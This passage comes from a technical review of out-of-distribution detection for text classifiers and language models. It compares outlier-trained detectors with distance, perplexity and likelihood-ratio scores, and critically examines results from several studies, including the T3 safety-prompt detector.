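| 200 ImageNet classes | DUL | 85.7% | 75.6% | 49.1% |

Accuracy on normal photos hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed a 15-point loss on noisy ones. On ImageNet, the loss disappeared along with most of the benefit, perhaps because outlier exposure barely changed that classifier.

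In theory, outlier exposure lowers a classifier's confidence without changing its answers. The formula for the ideal prediction shows why real classifiers lose accuracy anyway. Suppose there are ten classes and the true class of an input has a probability of 0.9, but the input is so unusual that λq(x) is 99 times p(x). The ideal classifier assigns 0.108 to the true class and 0.099 to each of the others. The gap is less than one percentage point, so a small error in a real network can change the answer. Inputs with a background shift are vulnerable to this because their p(x) is low.

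Zhang, Feng and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same implication. Let R be the average outlier loss on the test outliers, which is at least log K, and let d measure how differently classifiers can behave on the shifted inputs and on the outliers. Then

loss on shifted inputs ≥ C − √(2(R − log K)) − 2d

where C doesn't depend on the particular classifier. As training brings R down towards log K, the lower bound rises. It is strongest when the shifted inputs resemble the outliers, so that d is small. The loss here is cross-entropy, which goes up when confidence falls even if every answer stays right, so the theorem alone doesn't prove that accuracy must drop.

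The harm to normal inputs is also avoidable, at least for images. DUL has the network output a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set. Training makes this distribution more spread out for outliers but keeps its average close to the network's earlier prediction, so the network can flag an input and still classify it confidently. Putting a smaller weight on the outlier loss also reduces the harm. In a separate comparison, the smallest weight tried for outlier exposure cut the share of outliers accepted from 35% to 8% and raised the error rate on noisy photos from 9.6% to 13.6%. A weight 1,000 times larger cut the share accepted only to 5.6% and raised the error rate to 18.5%.

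No text experiment seems to have measured accuracy under background shift before and after outlier exposure. The nearest evidence, on ID accuracy, comes from Abbas and colleagues, who compared two detectors for their toxicity classifier, both trained on outliers written by a language model. Adding an OOD class to the classifier lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 90.0%, and it accepted 10.2% of film reviews. A separate binary detector accepted 8.1% and left the classifier's accuracy unchanged. The separate detector would also leave the classifier's accuracy on shifted inputs unchanged, though it may wrongly reject some of them.

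### Whether the task is misspecified

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that most OOD detectors fail because they measure something other than the probability that an input comes from a different source. Some use a classifier's confidence, which indicates how certain the label is, and others use the distance between embeddings, which indicates how unusual the features are. For example, ImageNet photos that contain several objects get low confidence although they are ID, and uncertainty scores separate them from outliers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers also give confident labels to many pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes.

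Combining the two kinds of score doesn't help when in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution embeddings overlap, because both scores depend on those embeddings. Estimating uncertainty in the model's parameters doesn't solve the problem either, because that uncertainty shrinks as the ID data grow, even though more ID data doesn't make outliers any rarer.

Even a perfect estimate of the ID density p(x) would not be enough, because p(x) depends on how the data is represented. Suppose ID inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so none is more typical than another. If we record their squares instead, the density becomes highest near 0, and some of the same inputs now seem more normal than others. The ratio q(x)/p(x) stays the same, because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point.

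All of this is an argument against ID-only detectors. One version of the paper is titled *Position: supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection*, where "supervised" refers to class labels, not to training on outliers. Li, Lu and colleagues make a narrower claim about trained detectors. They call an extra class for "anything else" the most natural solution, but add that its examples must be representative of future outliers. They consider this unrealistic in many applications, such as self-driving cars, because the outliers are different each time.

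Their one text experiment also tests ID-only scores. They took BART, a language model fine-tuned on MultiNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID pairs, four confidence-based scores accepted 95.0–95.7% of pairs from SNLI, which is no better than chance. They accepted 82.6–88.4% of pairs from QNLI, which matches questions with sentences from Wikipedia. (The paper's main text gives a figure of over 92% for QNLI, which doesn't agree with its own table.)

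The SNLI result is weaker evidence of failure than the QNLI result. SNLI has the same three labels as MultiNLI and differs mainly in its source, image captions. This is a background shift, and an ideal classifier's confidence carries no information about such shifts. If BART labels the SNLI pairs well, accepting them is the right decision, but its accuracy on them isn't reported. QNLI is a different task, so the high acceptance rate there is a problem.

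The best reply to the misspecification argument is that few operators need to detect every possible difference. A banking assistant receives requests from largely the same customers each month, and the unsupported requests often recur. If its training outliers come from those unsupported requests, the density ratio is the right quantity for its classifier to estimate. The customer-service conversations described earlier, where unlabelled dialogues greatly improved detection, had this kind of match between the training outliers and the requests to be detected.

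Broader pretraining strengthens the reply, because it gives detectors better features. In Li, Lu and colleagues' comparison of image models, with maximum softmax probability as the score, a standard network accepted 77.4% of the photos from other classes, while the largest pretrained model accepted 56.2%. With the largest raw value as the score, they accepted 80.4% and 44.8%. Detection improved especially sharply for models whose pretraining data included the collection the outliers came from. Large language models have likewise seen text on almost any subject a customer might raise. But accepting 45% of outliers is still a poor result, and Kamiński and colleagues' conversations show that current language models' features don't make a probe robust to a new format.

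The argument is therefore convincing against claims of general OOD detection, including by trained detectors, but much less convincing against detection for an assistant with a narrow scope and a steady supply of real requests. The original objection still largely applies to open-ended assistants, because nobody can list the likely shifts in advance.

### Which failures more labels can repair

The best remedy for the first failure is to train on labelled examples of the new kind of outlier. When Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on conversations instead of single questions, the AUROC rose to about 0.93, although a classifier that counted words did equally well. Stacey and colleagues explain why relabelling can work for error probes. After a shift, the activations still contained information about whether an answer was right, and a linear probe trained on the new dataset could find it.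 But the relation between the activations and correctness had changed, so more labels from the old dataset would only give a more precise estimate of the old relation.

Labels can fix overlap when the embedding contains the difference but the score gives it too little weight, as with the posts about Mac hardware. If the embedding lacks the difference, the developer also has to fine-tune the model or read other parts of it. Even that may not be enough. The model that Abbas and colleagues fine-tuned on real outliers still accepted about half of the texts involving discrimination and hate speech. The ID data included texts labelled unethical, so many texts could reasonably belong to both groups, and more labels can't fully separate them.

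For background shift, the useful labels are on normal inputs. An operator can collect supported requests from a new group of customers or a new version of the app and add them to the ID data, so that style no longer predicts the label. Someone still has to decide which shifted inputs the system should accept. Grading the model's answers on a few hundred of these inputs would inform that decision better than collecting thousands more outliers.

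## Comparison with detectors that use no outliers

An ID-only detector needs only examples of normal inputs, which most operators already have. Labelled outliers are therefore worth collecting only if they improve on the best ID-only detector. Most experiments use maximum softmax probability as the baseline, but it often isn't the best. The main alternatives for text use distances between embeddings or the probabilities that language models assign to a text. Much of the evidence on these alternatives dates from 2021 to 2023 and comes from models that are now old, but the scores are still in use.

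### Distances to ID texts

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that ID embeddings form Gaussian clusters. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this assumption by measuring how far a new text's embedding u is from u₍ₖ₎, its k-th nearest neighbour among the ID texts:

s(x) = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

Suppose the ID texts form two tight groups, at −0.5 and 0.5 along one axis. A text at 0 lies at their mean, so it looks perfectly normal under a single Gaussian, but its nearest neighbour is 0.5 away. Researchers usually scale all embeddings to length 1 before measuring distances.

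Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, applied both scores to RoBERTa without fine-tuning it. With 20 Newsgroups as the ID data, the AUROC was 1.000 on six of seven outlier datasets and about 0.99 on the other, IMDB. Fine-tuning on the newsgroup topics made detection worse. The share of sentence pairs from the inference dataset RTE that were wrongly accepted as ID rose from 0% to at least 24.8%. They explain that the pretrained model puts each domain in its own cluster, but fine-tuning splits the ID cluster into one cluster per topic, and outliers then land in the gaps between them.

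These tests were very easy, though. Newsgroup posts are much longer than the sentences in SST-2, one of the outlier datasets. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same pair of datasets by the raw probability of each text under Llama 2, the AUROC was 0.008. Longer texts have lower probabilities, so this score mostly measures length. Reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.992, and counting words would probably work almost as well.

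The results were much weaker when the ID data and outliers were news stories on different topics. Without fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.550 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.816 for nearest neighbours. Fine-tuning on the ID topics raised these to 0.877 and 0.925, so it improves detection of near outliers, although it makes far ones harder to detect.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, repeated the comparison with LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. Their best score overall was the cosine similarity to the most similar ID example, with the sign reversed:

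s(x) = −maxᵢ cos(z, zᵢ)

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos, so this score ranks texts exactly as the nearest-neighbour score does with k = 1. To test near outliers, they split the banking intents in CLINC150 in half and used one half as ID data and the other as outliers. They did the same with the travel intents. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Banking | Travel |
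|---|---|---|
| 7B, not fine-tuned | 0.891 | 0.887 |
| 65B, not fine-tuned | 0.956 | 0.976 |
| 7B, fine-tuned on one query per intent | 0.905 | 0.910 |
| 7B, fine-tuned on ten queries per intent | 0.968 | 0.982 |
| 7B, fine-tuned on all ID queries | 0.964 | 0.978 |

Ten labelled ID queries per intent gave the small model a slightly larger improvement than a ninefold increase in size would have. An operator with intent labels should use them before paying anyone to write outliers.

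Liu and colleagues also found that the model could still detect far outliers after fine-tuning if they trained it to write the name of the correct class instead of adding a classification layer. They attribute the success of cosine similarity to LLaMA's embeddings, which point in more varied directions than RoBERTa's. The average cosine between two sentences was about 0.5 for LLaMA and 0.999 for RoBERTa. This can't be the full explanation, because the nearest-neighbour score that worked so well on RoBERTa also depends only on angles, and a ranking can use very small differences between them.

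### Perplexity and confidence

A language model can score a text without any comparison to stored examples. Its perplexity on a text of T tokens is

s(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Averaging over tokens removes most of the effect of length. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, by Arora and colleagues, compares the perplexity of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the ID texts with the maximum softmax probability of a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier. The last column below shows their "oracle", the word-count classifier trained on labelled outliers from the test source. All figures are AUROCs.

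| ID data | Outliers | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence | Trained on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, five topics | News, 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 | 0.720 |
| Wikipedia, four categories | Wikipedia, ten others | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 | 0.996 |
| SST-2 film reviews | Yelp reviews | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 | 0.998 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | MNLI sentence pairs | Background | 0.967 | 0.756 | 0.997 |
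| MNLI sentence pairs | The same kind of pairs with a repeated phrase added | Background | 0.196 | 0.516 | 1.000 |

Confidence did better than perplexity on both semantic shifts, but perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts between ordinary datasets. This agrees with the theory that an ideal classifier's confidence does not depend on the background, although there were only two semantic pairs. Choosing between the scores therefore requires some idea of which type of shift to expect.

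The last row shows how perplexity can fail badly. The experimenters appended "and true is true" five times to one sentence of each pair. Repetition makes text easier to predict, so the altered pairs scored as more normal than the originals. A classifier that had seen the phrase in training detected it every time.

On the news topics, the classifier trained on outliers did worse than RoBERTa's confidence. It had labelled outliers of exactly the right kind, but it used word counts, which are a poor way to tell 36 topics from five others. Labelled outliers therefore don't make up for weak features, and the classifier's score is not an upper limit on how well other detectors can do.

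### The ratio of two language models

Zhang and colleagues divide the probability of a text under the original, or base, model by its probability under a version fine-tuned on the ID data:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Suppose a banking request has a log probability of −32 under the base model and −20 under the fine-tuned one. The log ratio is −12, which marks the request as normal. If a request for a sonnet gets −55 and −60, its log ratio is +5, which marks it as OOD. Longer text has a lower probability under both models, so the effect of length largely cancels in the ratio. On the newsgroup posts and SST-2 sentences, the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.008 for raw probability.

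This is the density ratio that a trained detector estimates, with the base model's density used in place of the outlier density q(x). The method needs no outliers because the base model's enormous pretraining corpus serves the same purpose as a web crawl. In an earlier test with GPT-2, the ratio was inferior to another ID-only method, but it did better with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

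On near outliers, the AUROC for Llama 2 7B was 0.994 on ROSTD, 0.993 on SNIPS (a dataset of voice-assistant requests) and 0.917 on CLINC150. A Mahalanobis distance that used the intent labels reached 0.998, 0.978 and 0.982 on the same three datasets. The labels helped most on CLINC150, which has by far the most intents.

The ratio worked poorly on short questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model answer each question and computed the ratio in four ways, using the question, the answer, both together, or the answer given the question. For a mathematics model given general yes-or-no questions, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.130 using the question alone and 0.751 using the answer given the question. For a legal model given the same questions, it had an AUROC of 0.131 using the answer given the question and 0.888 using the answer alone. They recommend using the answer alone,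 which kept the AUROC above 0.5 in every test but was not always the best version. An operator would need some outliers to find out which version works.

Their spam experiment directly measures what labelled outliers add. For the detector that used no spam, they fine-tuned a model on legitimate messages and compared it with the base model. For the detector that used spam, they also fine-tuned the base model on spam and took the ratio of the two fine-tuned models' likelihoods. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 7B.

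| Messages | Raw probability, no spam | Ratio, no spam | Ratio, with spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

Labelled spam improved detection on all three datasets, but only slightly on Enron. The ratio computed without spam did worst on text messages, where spammers misspell words to avoid filters. The base model also assigns low probability to these spellings, so the ratio stays low. Detectors trained against a web crawl had a similar problem with legal text, since both methods fail on outliers that don't resemble general web text.

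### Recent comparisons

Newer benchmarks suggest that the choice of embedding matters more than the choice of ID-only detector. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao, 2025) compared detectors on embeddings from many language models and found that deep networks did no better than nearest neighbours or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the ID data. *TAD-Bench* (2025) reports that spam forms compact clusters in embedding space, while hate speech and offensive language are scattered among normal texts. A distance score can't find outliers that lie among normal texts, even with careful tuning.

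Work on detecting AI-written text shows the same trade-off between familiar and unfamiliar data. In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (2026), trained detectors clearly beat training-free ones on familiar domains, but both kinds got worse under distribution shift.

Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Texts Are Outliers* that binary classifiers fail on new domains because human writing is too varied to form a single class. They treat machine-written text as ID and human text as OOD. On a dataset with ten domains, replacing an ordinary classification head with a Deep SVDD loss raised the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.983. On unseen domains, the three versions of their detector scored between 0.960 and 0.980.

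All three versions use outliers, however, because they also train the encoder to separate human from machine texts. One also penalises human texts directly for looking normal. The experiment is better evidence for Deep SAD's way of using labelled outliers than for doing without them. The comparisons with other detectors are also unreliable, since the paper reports two different AUROCs for Binoculars on the same dataset, 0.617 in a table and 0.881 in the text.

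### Trust The Typical

The boldest recent case against collecting outliers concerns safety filters. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, train a detector called T3 on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. They report up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models, which learn from labelled harmful text. T3 works as follows:

1. Three embedding models each turn a prompt into a vector of length 1.
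2. Around each of m safe reference prompts, T3 draws a ball just large enough to reach its k nearest reference neighbours. "Precision" records whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls. "Density" is the number of balls it falls inside, divided by km.
3. T3 draws another ball around the new prompt, reaching its k nearest neighbours among the other prompts in the test batch. "Recall" is the share of reference prompts inside this ball, and "coverage" records whether there are any.
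4. The four features from three embedding models make 12 numbers. T3 fits a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class SVM to these numbers for safe prompts, then flags prompts that fit poorly.

A safe prompt has an expected density of 1/m, meaning it falls inside k balls on average. A prompt far from all the reference prompts falls inside none.

Ganguly and colleagues' headline result is a 37-fold reduction in FPR95 on OffensEval, a dataset of offensive posts, from 75.2% for what they call the best baseline to 2.0% for T3. But the commercial classifier Perspective API had an FPR95 of 51.7%, so the reduction from the best baseline is about 26-fold. On comments from news sites, Perspective API did slightly better than T3, with 14.1% against 17.2%.

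These figures are probably not false-alarm rates either, but the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector flags 5% of safe ones. Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But in one test with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, they report 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but not a whole number out of 250. On another benchmark they report 22.17%, which is 133 of its 600 toxic prompts but not a whole number of its 1,500 safe ones. T3's low scores would still be impressive, but they would mean that it misses fewer harmful prompts at a fixed false-alarm rate.

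### Typical of safe prompts or of their source

In most of these tests, the safe prompts come from collections of instructions for chat assistants and the harmful texts from other sources. T3 could do well on hateful tweets just because a tweet doesn't look like an instruction. The trained classifiers judge content, so they don't benefit from this difference. For each dataset, the table compares the AUROC of the better version of T3 with that of the best trained classifier.

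| Harmful texts | Form | T3 | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval | Tweets | 0.990 | 0.938 |
| CivilComments | News-site comments | 0.968 | 0.971 |
| AdvBench | Requests | 0.968 | 0.891 |
| HarmBench | Requests | 0.810 | 0.889 |
| BeaverTails | Requests | 0.728 | 0.853 |
| XSTest | Requests | 0.679 | 0.842 |

T3 does much worse on most of the requests, which look more like the safe instructions. Its AUROCs are above 0.99 on policy violations about code and human resources, but the safe half of that test is made up of general instructions. A detector that flagged every question about human resources, even harmless ones, could score just as well.

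OR-Bench offers a fairer test because its safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark. The safe ones are harmless requests that models sometimes refuse. If the reading of FPR95 above is right, T3 missed 22.2% of toxic prompts at the threshold that accepts 95% of safe ones. Among the trained classifiers, DuoGuard missed 43.5% and Llama Guard 14.8%. So T3 can detect more than a prompt's source. But it had trained on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts, an advantage the trained classifiers didn't have. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard did well because it overfit the dataset, but that explanation is odd because T3 was the detector they fitted to it.

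Two other tests on mixed data are less conclusive. T3 had the highest AUROC, 0.888, on the human-labelled part of WildGuardMix, which contains both harmful and harmless prompts. However, the experimenters took the safe half of the test from their usual instruction collections and counted harmless prompts written in an adversarial style as harmful. On HH-RLHF, where people chose the better of two responses, every method performed close to chance. The two responses often differ by only a few words, and the preferred one may contain profanity, so this test may be too hard to be informative.

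T3 has another problem that would appear only in use, because recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the batch. If a batch contains many harmful prompts from one benchmark, each has other harmful prompts close by, so its ball is small and contains few safe reference prompts. If a single harmful prompt arrives among n − 1 safe ones, its ball has to reach the k nearest safe prompts in the batch, and on average it contains a share k/n of the reference prompts. Ganguly and colleagues derive the same value for a safe prompt, and their argument doesn't depend on where the prompt lies. Recall and coverage therefore can't distinguish a lone harmful prompt from a safe one.

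Detection is much weaker with only precision and density than with all four features. On four datasets, FPR95 was between 0.1% and 1.6% with all four and between 21% and 35% with only those two. The paper doesn't state how the batches were mixed, so an operator who rarely receives harmful prompts may get far worse results than those published.

### Head-to-head results

The table below includes only experiments that compared detectors with and without training outliers on the same test data. A shift is "known" if the training outliers came from the same source as the test outliers. "Accepted" is the share of outliers accepted at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ID data, so lower is better. Every detector needs ID data.

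| Study | Test outliers | Outliers required | Shift | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Spam text messages | Labelled spam | Known, near | AUROC 0.960 | AUROC 1.000 |
| Arora and colleagues | News on 36 other topics | Labelled news stories | Known, near | AUROC 0.789 | AUROC 0.720 |
| Larson and colleagues | Out-of-scope requests | 100 labelled requests | Known, near | 52.3% caught | 40.3% caught |
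| Larson and colleagues | Out-of-scope requests | 250 labelled requests | Known, near | 52.3% caught | 59.2% caught |
| Abbas and colleagues | Toxic statements about minorities | Labelled statements | Known, near | 83.8% accepted | 4.8% accepted |
| Abbas and colleagues | Maths problems | Labelled problems | Known, far | 96.4% accepted | 0.0% accepted |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Out-of-scope requests | 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | Unknown, near | AUROC 0.967 | AUROC 0.961 |
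| Hofmann and colleagues | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 10,000 web texts | Unknown, near | 12.9% accepted | 0.05% accepted |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Legal text | 100,000 web sentences | Unknown, near | 89.2% accepted | 95.9% accepted |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Reddit posts and chat dialogues | 10,000 web texts | Unknown, far | About 0% accepted | About 0% accepted |

The rows aren't equally well controlled. Hofmann and colleagues changed only the training of one detector, whereas Arora and colleagues compared a large pretrained model with a word-count classifier. Abbas and colleagues' ID-only scores were weak choices for detecting maths problems, which a distance between embeddings might have detected easily.

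### When labelled outliers are worth their cost

If the same unsupported requests keep arriving, labelled examples of them are usually worth collecting. The examples help most when the outliers lie among normal texts in embedding space, as hate speech does, because a distance score then separates the two poorly. Larson and colleagues' results suggest that 100 examples may be too few for a classifier with an extra class, although the classifier's cut-off was also badly suited to the test.

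For unknown shifts that are far from the ID data, an operator can start with a good embedding model and a nearest-neighbour score. Outliers can add little where this score already detects the shift almost perfectly.

Near outliers from an unknown source are the hardest to plan for. Training with web text as the outliers helped with news articles and hurt with legal text, and neither result was predictable from the ID data alone. Class labels and fine-tuning on the ID task are safer first steps because they don't require guessing what the outliers will be like. The objection that ID-only scores measure the wrong quantity still applies, but training on the wrong kind of outliers doesn't fix that problem.

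An operator who has only a few dozen labelled outliers may do better to use them to choose a detector than to train one. On text-message spam, choosing raw probability over the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.960. On the legal model's questions, choosing the right version of the ratio raised it from 0.131 to 0.888. Differences this large can show up even in a small sample, provided the sample resembles the outliers the detector will encounter in use.
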